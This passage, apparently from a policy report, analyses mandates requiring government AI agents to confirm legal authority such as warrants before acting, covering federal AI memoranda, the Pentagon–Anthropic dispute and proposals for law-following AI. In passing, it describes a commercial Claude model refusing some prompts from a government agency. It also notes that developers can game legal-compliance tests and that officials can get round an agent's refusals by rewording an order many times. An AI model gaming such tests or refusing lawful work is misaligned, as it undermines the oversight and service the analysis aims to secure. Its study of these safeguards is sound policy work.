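The times are illustrative, but both deadlines should be short. If the court's system is down, the gate should still allow the search, keep counting time toward the deadlines and send the notice as soon as it can. An ordinary request, however, should wait for a human official when the registry doesn't respond.

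The law should specify which officials can declare an emergency. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court excluded wiretap evidence because the Attorney General's executive assistant, whom the statute did not authorize, had approved the application. An AI agent should never be able to declare an emergency.

Locking the data is better than the immediate deletion the EU requires, because the data may be the best evidence of an unlawful search. The lock must also cover the agent's notes, summaries and messages to other agents. In one leak investigation, a reporter's phone records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years before the Inspector General's staff established that the FBI had obtained them improperly.

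Locking the agent's findings, however securely, cannot make an officer forget them. British law partly allows for this. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, acts done under an urgent warrant before a judge refuses it remain lawful. The override is also unsuitable for missile strikes or arrests, because a later refusal cannot undo them. For such actions, a mandate could require a second official's approval before the AI acts.

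### Repeated declarations and false facts

An official could try to avoid the court by declaring a new emergency every 48 hours. The gate should therefore reject a second declaration for the same phone and the same facts unless a judge has approved the first. If new facts arise, a more senior official could declare another emergency, and the court would see both declarations together.

Officials could also spread their requests across many phones. The headquarters unit issued about 16 exigent letters a month, and a court receiving a running count would have seen the pattern within weeks. But a fixed limit would be risky because real crises can involve many phones. In a 2006 bomb plot investigation, one of the FBI's retroactive letters listed 735 numbers. Above a certain number, the gate could require a senior official's signature and alert the judge immediately, while still letting urgent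 searches proceed.

False claims of an emergency are harder to stop. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police had used forged emergency requests to obtain customer data from Apple and Meta in 2021. Requiring a digital signature would block most impostors, but not a real officer who lies. The authority check could also require a missing-person report or an emergency call number, but neither may exist in the first minutes.

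The wording of the declaration could also deter lying. FBI staff signed a false standard letter hundreds of times, yet an official familiar with one of the operations refused to put a specific false claim in writing. So the officer should have to write the reasons for the declaration, with no prewritten options and no draft from the AI agent. An agent that wrote a plausible emergency for an officer to approve with a click would work much like the phone company employee's desktop icon. A lieutenant who wrote a convincing lie could still give police up to 48 hours of access to one phone's location before a judge had to approve the search.

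## Federal AI memoranda and contract terms

No general federal AI policy requires an AI system to obtain a warrant number, a signed declaration or any other proof of legal authority before it acts. The White House budget office makes agencies test risky AI systems and assess their effects before using them, but it exempts military and intelligence systems. Limits on those systems have come largely from contracts, and in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic would not accept this for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Two federal courts have since ruled on the blacklisting, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon.

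### What agencies must do before using AI

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write rules for agencies' use of AI, and left military and intelligence systems to a separate memorandum. OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025) explains that when AI affected people's rights, agencies also had to assess fairness, notify people harmed by a decision and give them a way to opt out of AI-enabled decisions. Later that year, M-24-18 applied the same approach to purchasing.

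President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 OMB replaced both memoranda. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), now covers use and has a single category, "high-impact AI". ML Strategies, a consultancy, summarizes this as AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions about matters such as civil liberties, privacy, housing, credit, health and safety. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, and have someone independent review it before an official accepts the risk. If they cannot reduce the risks properly, they must stop using the system. M-25-21 drops the extra duties on fairness, notice and opting out.

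M-25-22 covers purchasing. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, it applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, and agencies are expected to determine at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which carries out a Trump order against "woke AI" by requiring contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

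The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for national security AI was the only one of these policies written for military and intelligence systems. It banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights.

| Policy | Required before use | Who can relax it | National security systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | Left to OMB | Left to OMB | Left to a separate memorandum |
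| M-24-10 and M-24-18, 2024 | Impact assessment, testing and independent evaluation; contract terms to support them | Agency's chief AI officer, for the minimum practices | Exempt |
| National security framework, 2024 | Risk assessment and testing for high-impact uses | Agency's chief AI officer, for the minimum practices | Covered |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22, 2025 | Testing, impact assessment and independent review of high-impact AI | Agency's chief AI officer, for the minimum practices | Exempt |
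| M-26-04, 2025 | Contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality | Agencies, for existing contracts that are impracticable to change | Exceptions allowed |

None of these policies requires an AI system to confirm legal authority. M-25-21 instead requires each agency's chief AI officer to work with other officials to ensure that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. A federal police agency that wanted an AI agent to request phone location records could test the agent, assess its effect on privacy, obtain an independent review and approve it. The agent could then make 10,000 requests without checking for a warrant. The Fourth Amendment would still bind the agency, but the memorandum's pre-deployment steps apply to the system as a whole, not to each request.

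A careful reviewer might notice the missing warrant check during the impact assessment. OMB could make this much more likely by requiring every assessment to list the legal preconditions for the system's actions and explain how the system confirms each one. OMB could add this requirement through a short amendment, without a vote in Congress.

Waivers would be a weakness. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an agency's chief AI officer can waive M-25-21's minimum practices, but the agency must publish the waiver. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that it must also publish a justification. The same officer must promote AI adoption across the agency, which could create a conflict of interest. However, a waiver can lift only OMB's own requirements, so an agency that needs a warrant still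 needs one.

The national security exemption matters more because it would cover most of the searches of Section 702 data and nearly all of the strike decisions described earlier. Under federal law, national security systems include those used for intelligence activities, for commanding military forces and as an integral part of weapons. M-25-21 would still generally apply to tax audits, benefit payments and ordinary criminal investigations.

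M-26-04 is a useful procedural precedent for requiring government AI to check legal authority before acting. The president issued an order about how language models should behave, OMB turned it into instructions, and agencies had to write those instructions into contracts. An authorization mandate could be imposed the same way, but it could also be rescinded, as M-24-10 was after about a year.

### The Pentagon's order and Anthropic's refusal

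In a memo dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put any-lawful-use language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads this second instruction as covering a model's built-in refusals as well as the vendor's contract terms.

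The order conflicted with Anthropic's existing restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

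Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said the company was concerned that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

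### What a vendor forbids and what the law requires

Anthropic's two restrictions were not authorization checks. The company chose them itself, and they applied whatever a judge, Congress or a commander had approved.

| Request to the AI | Anthropic's two limits | Authorization check |
|---|---|---|
| Search one American's messages under a valid warrant | Allowed | Allowed |
| Make the same search without the warrant it requires | Not covered | Blocked |
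| Profile millions of Americans from public posts, where the law requires no prior approval | Barred | Allowed |
| Operate a fully autonomous weapon that has passed every required review and has a commander's approval | Barred | Allowed |

The third row is the case that worried Amodei. An authorization check would not prevent it, because the law permits that kind of surveillance without any approval for the check to confirm. The check could address the case in the second row, but Anthropic's two restrictions would not. A single unlawful search is not mass surveillance, so the Pentagon could have accepted all of Anthropic's terms and still used Claude for such a search without violating them.

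The dispute did include something like an authorization check, in which the company would have given the authorization. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any other control over operations.

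If Michael's account of the meeting is right, the Pentagon had a fair complaint. A commander should not have to call a software company during an operation, and voters cannot remove the person who answers. But the complaint is about who gives approval, so it is a weak objection to software that confirms approval from the officer or judge the law already names.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress sends disputes under one of the laws directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Differences in the laws' wording turned out to matter.

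| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| The conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
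| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government relied entirely on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter a model it has delivered, shut it down or see what the Pentagon types into it. The limits on Claude Gov's use were "purely contractual", and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

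Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. Michael undermined the Pentagon's own case when he emailed Amodei about the contract language on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, and wrote "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

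Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" in the definition to mean only arranging or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow a function, so a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central sentence, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

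In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas considered the model's training as well as the contract. He wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. Anthropic answered that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever.

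Lin's account makes one of the refusals the government relied on look less serious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

On free speech, Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument from timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 and acted against it only after it refused the any-lawful-use term. The timing is good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation, but it explains less well why Hegseth forbade contractors to do even non-military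 business with the company. Lin was reviewing that order, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 act.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the statute and did not address the free speech question. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive acts carried out by deception, not a company's open enforcement of its contract terms. She warned that any vendor that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

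Henderson's reading seems better because a published usage policy that the customer agreed to is very different from sabotage, though the majority is right that "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two rulings on the statutes are compatible.

The majority's reading makes it commercially dangerous for developers to train models to refuse. If motive is irrelevant, a vendor that trains its model to refuse to conduct a search without a warrant might be "denying" a function just as much as a vendor that objects to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have a much weaker argument if a statute required the refusal, because the same law would bind the department. The D.C. Circuit did not have to consider that situation.

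Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The designation under the 2018 act remains in place until a court decides otherwise.

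### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth announced the blacklisting, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Tillipman's analysis shows that the published terms are structured differently from Anthropic's. OpenAI's terms allow any lawful use, then refer to existing rules on autonomous weapons, surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in domestic law enforcement. OpenAI says the terms refer to those laws and policies "as they exist today", which would stop the Pentagon from loosening its own directive and relying on the new version. The full contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how that would work.

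OpenAI faced a public backlash, and on 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments. One provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. The company also said that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using its services.

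These terms come closer to an authorization mandate than Anthropic's did, because they rely on public law instead of the company's judgment. But the published language does not require anyone to confirm legal authority before a particular use, and it leaves the Pentagon to decide, at the moment of use, what the law allows. An any-lawful-use clause formally excludes a search that lacks a required warrant, but in practice the clause would permit the search if a Pentagon lawyer concluded that no warrant was necessary.

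The word "intentionally" creates another loophole. If an analyst asks the system to summarize a foreign target's contacts and the summary includes a detailed profile of an American among them, the Pentagon could argue that it never intended to surveil the American, much as the FBI long treated its participants filter as mere sorting. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or adding controls that apply whenever such results appear.

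### Why the contract remedy comes too late

Suppose OpenAI believed that the military had used its model for surveillance that the contract forbids. Under an ordinary federal contract, Tillipman explains, the company would usually have to keep providing the service while it pursued a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. It might win months or years later, long after the surveillance took place, and the usual remedy is money.

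The company's position could be even weaker. Reporting suggests that many military AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that are exempt from most procurement rules. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover them, so the parties have only the dispute procedures they negotiated. A developer may also have no direct contract with the government for the use in question. Claude, for example, reached classified networks through a platform run by Palantir, a defence software company, and the terms of such a deployment may be in an agreement between Palantir and Claude's developer, Anthropic.

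Ending the contract withdraws the model from lawful as well as unlawful work, and it can't reverse a search that has already happened. It also may not be possible. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

All these remedies also work only if the vendor learns of the breach. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so a breach could continue indefinitely without the company knowing. The person under surveillance is even less likely to know, and is not a party to the contract.

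OpenAI says it will run its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software, and have its own security-cleared staff involved. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because software can stop a use while it is happening. She also points out that the published terms don't establish which prevails if the safety software blocks something that the any-lawful-use term permits. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," which suggests that the company would find it hard to insist on blocking it.

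An external gate that blocked actions lacking legally required approval would largely avoid this conflict, because the any-lawful-use term doesn't cover those actions anyway. The parties could still disagree about whether the law requires approval for a given action, so the contract would need to list the actions that trigger the check.

### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to extend the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

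The draft did not define a discretionary policy. If a statute required an AI agent to refuse a search without a warrant, the refusal would not be discretionary. But if the developer had chosen on its own to train the agent to refuse such searches, a contracting officer could plausibly call the refusal a breach, even though the search was illegal. Under the draft, vendors did not have to retrain their models or alter their weights, so it was unclear what a vendor should do about a refusal that came from training. The refusals would keep putting the vendor in breach, yet it would have no duty to fix them.

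Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a revised version on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts for government contractors.

| Term | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
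| Refusals based on vendor policy | Barred | No bar |
| Ideological neutrality | Vendor makes "commercial efforts" | Vendor must ensure it |
| Record of the system's steps | Required | Required |
| Changes for a single order | Both sides could agree to revise some paragraphs | Contracting officer must authorize any change in writing |

The narrower licence helps keep government AI within its authority. If an agency buys a system to answer questions about benefits, the contract no longer lets the agency use it to look for immigration violations just because that would be lawful. The agency would have to change the order, which would leave a written record naming the official who approved the change.

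The revision may still discourage refusals indirectly. GSA can test a system for bias without warning and need not disclose its benchmarks in advance. A vendor that loses its contract over bias may have to pay part of the cost of removing the system. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to examine how their providers' safety policies handle politically sensitive questions. A vendor worried about GSA's tests might train its model to refuse less often, including when a refusal would be legally correct.

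The revised clause was still a proposal when GSA stopped taking comments on 3 August. Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add the clause to existing contracts in bulk through the next update of its main purchasing programme.

Both versions require the system to summarize its steps and keep them available for audit, but neither requires it to record its legal authority for those steps. GSA could add a term requiring the system to record the warrant number or appropriation code for each listed action and to stop if neither exists.

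An agency has the most power over a vendor before it accepts and pays for a product, so it should test then whether the system checks legal authority as the contract requires. It could give the system an expired warrant, a forged one and a genuine one for the wrong phone, and refuse delivery if the system accepted any of them. This would avoid the slow disputes that Tillipman describes. It would not help if the agency itself wanted to skip the check, because the agency and the vendor could agree to drop the requirement unless a statute forbade it.

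## Proposals for a general mandate and the constitutional objections

Legal scholars have proposed two forms of a general authorization mandate. One would fund government AI agents only if tests show that they refuse to break specified laws. The other would ban AI from the most easily abused government work until Congress approves each system. Two surveillance bills before Congress would instead require officials to get warrants in more situations. The main constitutional objection to a mandate is that the president interprets the law for the executive branch, and a mandate could make government software follow a different interpretation.

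### Money only for agents that pass a test

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose a funding condition that would require an agency to prove that an AI agent is law-following before deploying it, using an evaluation method specified in advance. The condition would cover the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. It could exempt harmless work such as designing information leaflets for national parks.

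Suppose the FBI wanted an AI agent to collect evidence from suspects' online accounts. Testers might mix lawful orders with unlawful ones, such as orders to search under an expired warrant or to pick suspects by their political donations. The agent would have to reach a minimum score on this test before the FBI could spend money on it.

The pass mark should be very high. If an agent refuses 99% of unlawful orders, an official who words the same order in 100 different ways has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. The test should include repeated attempts, and the deployed system should report officials who keep trying. The Cambridge workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues lists other weaknesses of legal tests for AI. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, developers can game the test, and a good result in one jurisdiction may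 not carry over to another.

Congress would also have to choose which laws the mandate covers. In their original article, O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They don't insist on every law, since refraining from murder matters far more than refraining from jaywalking. They would also let agents run some legal risk, because the law is often unclear. To enforce legal preconditions, Congress could write a shorter, more exact list of the statutes that require a warrant, an appropriation or a presidential proclamation.

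Their proposal to make agents duty-bearing "legal actors" also requires the law to treat an agent's actions as the agent's own. They defend giving agents duties without rights by comparing them to young children, who have the reverse: many rights and few duties. If a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they write, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to an existing parallel in Spanish law.

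Some workshop participants worried that this idea would draw attention away from developers. Others doubted that anyone could fairly judge whether an agent had broken the law without giving it some rights, such as a right to a lawyer or an appeal, and the workshop report agreed. Many laws also depend on intent, which O'Keefe and colleagues would treat as a plan or disposition to bring about a result, whether or not the machine has inner experience. A funding condition could avoid most of these disputes. Congress can refuse to pay for an agent that fails a test without deciding whether the agent owed anyone a duty, much as it can refuse to pay for an aircraft that fails an inspection.

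### Approval for each system

A law-following agent can still exploit gaps in the law, so O'Keefe, who co-wrote the article, later proposed a second safeguard in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). The paper describes a hypothetical system that searches for possible crimes by combining purchased data, public camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, all lawfully collected. The system then obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. A malicious government could use it to scrutinize opponents and ignore allies, and defendants would struggle to prove selective prosecution. An authorization check would not prevent this, because every warrant would be genuine.

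The gaps are especially wide in national security. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, explains that few practices in this field are clearly illegal because courts have decided few cases. The author thinks the Pentagon could make a plausible legal argument even for stationing autonomous drones in every country, with orders to attack that country's leader if the software decided that doing so served American interests.

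O'Keefe's process would work like this:

1. Congress names certain "Protected Use Cases" and bans AI from them by default. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. An agency develops and tests a system, with generous funding from Congress.
3. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal covering the models, safeguards, test results, permitted users and purposes, and any later changes the agency wants to be free to make.
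4. Congress negotiates and then votes on an ordinary bill that allows this system alone. The bill can add reporting duties or a sunset.
5. After the bill becomes law, the agency deploys the system and Congress monitors it.

Congress would exempt testing and low-risk classes of AI, such as systems built for narrow tasks. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, and so would vendors who willfully helped them. O'Keefe compares these penalties with those in the Antideficiency Act, under which no one is known to have been prosecuted. The penalties might deter vendors more than employees, because a company could also lose other customers and investors.

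The default ban would make it much easier for Congress to block a deployment. At present, Congress can stop one only by passing a law, and if the president vetoes that law, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto. Under O'Keefe's plan, either chamber could stop a deployment by not passing the bill to authorize it.

Congress could not simplify the process by letting a committee give the approval. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overturn the executive branch's decision to allow an immigrant to stay. Congress has to act through a bill that both chambers pass and the president can sign or veto.

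O'Keefe also wants a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and some shared experts. It would examine proposed systems, including classified ones, and check the executive branch's test results. The office could advise Congress but probably could not approve systems, because *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars Congress from giving executive power to an official it can remove.

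Approving a system in advance does not establish that each later search has a warrant. Congress could fix this by making every approval require an authorization check. O'Keefe suggests that in risky cases, failing to comply with any required safeguard could void the approval. Under that rule, an agency that switched off the check would lose the right to use the system.

### Two bills that would require more warrants

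If the FBI can lawfully buy a month of someone's location history without a warrant, there is no warrant for an external gate to check. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data, according to *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Two bills would restrict such purchases.

| | Surveillance Accountability Act | Government Surveillance Reform Act |
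|---|---|---|
| Main rule | A warrant for most searches aimed at a person, and for any personal data a company holds | A warrant or similar order to read Americans' messages found in Section 702 data, to buy their data from brokers, or to obtain their location, browsing or chatbot records |
| Automation | Covers surveillance by "human, digital, or automated means" | Covers queries by "manual or automated means" and requires a record of each |
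| Emergency exception for the main rule | Exigent circumstances, with no reporting duty | For Section 702 data, an imminent threat of death or serious injury, with a report to the court and Congress within 14 days |
| Section 702 | Does not renew it | Renews it for four years |
| Introduced | 23 April 2026, by two House Republicans | 12 March 2026, by members of both parties in both chambers |

The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, is better suited to AI agents. Anyone running a query would have to create an electronic record of the search terms and the facts that justify the query. The agency would have to attribute each automated query to the officer or employee who caused it, so an official could not blame the software. The bill's definition of a query includes searching within earlier results, which would cover the FBI's participants filter. But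 a query still requires search terms, so the bill might not cover an agent that read a whole collection.

The Foundation for American Innovation identifies another gap: companies could still volunteer data other than location records without a warrant. U.S. Congress' *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026) would close it by requiring a warrant even when the company cooperates. But the bill may go too far in other respects. None of its exceptions permits face recognition in public places without the consent of the people scanned. Read literally, the bill would stop officials from scanning a railway station for an abducted child until they had a warrant.

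Neither bill has advanced. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, shows no action on the Surveillance Accountability Act or the House version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act since their referral to committee. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends, but their proposals may have a better chance in the next one. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections improved the outlook for privacy reform. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

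### The president's power to interpret the law

The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this power to the Attorney General and the Office of Legal Counsel. A February 2025 executive order made the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General controlling for all executive branch employees. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a mandate would conflict with this power if it made AI agents refuse to follow the president's interpretation.

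A defender of the president could argue that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected person, who has to decide what a law means to carry it out. If an official rejects the president's reading, the president can usually find someone else to do the job. A mandate would build the same refusal into every copy of an agency's software, and neither the president nor the voters could replace it without new legislation. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court protected the president from a comparable conflict by striking down a law that required the State Department, on request, to record Israel as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem. The law would have made the president contradict his position on which country controlled the city.

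The case for Congress starts with *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports, but the president's instructions also covered ships sailing from them. A captain followed the instructions, and the Supreme Court held him personally liable because the instructions could not authorize a seizure that the statute did not. If Congress can make a naval officer liable for relying on the president's reading of a statute, it can presumably decline to buy software that would follow such a reading. The president could still give the order to a human official, who would be accountable for carrying it out.

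Congress has the better argument on searches and spending, over which it plainly has power. *Zivotofsky* concerned recognition of foreign governments, a power the Supreme Court held belongs to the president alone. But Congress's argument would weaken if AI did nearly all of an agency's work, because there might be no human staff left to carry out the president's order. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are "good arguments" that a mandate is constitutional, but they want the case to be "airtight" because the current Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power.

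Congress could reduce the risk by requiring AI agents to check for documents instead of making legal judgments. For example, a statute could bar agents from opening an email account unless a court's registry held a warrant for it. The software would then apply a rule Congress had written, whereas a general duty to obey the Fourth Amendment would require it to interpret the Constitution, perhaps in conflict with the president's interpretation.

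### When government lawyers, a court and the vendor disagree

Suppose the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the FBI may buy location data without a warrant, but a federal appeals court then rules that the FBI needs one. Suppose also that the developer of the FBI's AI agent has trained its model to refuse such purchases everywhere. The AI agent needs a rule for deciding whether to follow the Office's opinion, the court's ruling or the developer's training.

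O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own legal reasoning, but warn that it might act on radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. Federal judges already do this when they apply state law and must predict how the state's highest court would rule. The agent could not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these would make its action legal.

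Prediction works poorly for questions that courts never decide, which are common in national security. The former CIA lawyer notes that someone challenging a weapon before its first use might be unable to show any injury, and that courts might treat the dispute as a political question. The Office of Legal Counsel often settles such questions, and the lawyer calls its current test for when a president can use force without Congress "laughably toothless".

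A mandate could set an order of priority:

| Source | When the system should follow it | Result in the location data example |
|---|---|---|
| A binding court ruling | Always, until a court suspends or overturns it | No purchase without a warrant in that court's region |
| A check listed in the mandate | Always, unless a court rules it invalid | No purchase anywhere if the list requires a warrant |
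| An Office of Legal Counsel opinion | When no ruling or listed check settles the question | Purchase allowed in other regions |
| The vendor's view | Never as the final answer | The model's refusal sends the request to a human official |

The vendor comes last because voters did not choose it, but its model may flag a problem that government lawyers missed. The Office of Legal Counsel keeps some of its opinions secret, so Congress could require agencies to send the relevant committees any opinion they build into an AI system. Legislators would then know which interpretation the software applies.

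Giving courts priority creates its own risk. If one trial judge could change the law for every government agent, a mistaken or eccentric ruling would spread immediately. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending these disputes first to three trial judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for some election cases.

### Conditions on military purchases

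Congress has broad power over what the military buys. The Constitution lets Congress raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces, and limits army appropriations to two years. O'Keefe points out that early Congresses set exact troop numbers and even daily rations. A requirement that targeting software pass a test, keep records or verify a commander's approval looks modest by comparison, and the president has no obvious constitutional right to a particular product.

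The president's best argument is that Congress could use a purchasing condition to control a battle. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote separately that Congress cannot interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". If a rule written by Congress caused software to reject an order during an attack, and the commander had no time to find a replacement, the condition would work much like an order from Congress to hold fire.

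A 2014 dispute shows how such a conflict might unfold. The Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo Bay detainees for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. An appropriations act barred the Pentagon from spending money on transfers that broke the notice rule. The administration argued that waiting would have interfered with the president's duty to protect soldiers. Only after the exchange did the Government Accountability Office conclude that the Pentagon had broken both the appropriations act and the Antideficiency Act.

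Congress would have the strongest constitutional case if it required the software to check for approval from a commander the president had authorized to give it, because this would enforce the president's own chain of command. It would also have a strong case for restricting AI used in domestic law enforcement, where the Posse Comitatus Act already limits the military. Its case would be weakest if it required its own consent to individual attacks in a war it had authorized.

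### Whether Congress is too slow

O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that asking it to judge complex technology could weaken the government's ability to do its work. He replies that it's hard to see how automating the executive branch could be "anything other than disastrous" without stronger oversight from Congress. He adds that Congress is already closely involved in major defence purchases. To limit delays, he would let Congress approve routine maintenance, interface changes and security updates in advance.

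The lapse of Section 702 shows the risk of relying on Congress to act in time. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the government says that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence for the president, relies on information collected under that law, yet Congress let it expire. A default ban would expose every protected use of AI to the same risk, including systems that could find missing children or stop attacks. If Congress were short of time, it might also attach approvals to the annual defence bill, where they would get little scrutiny.

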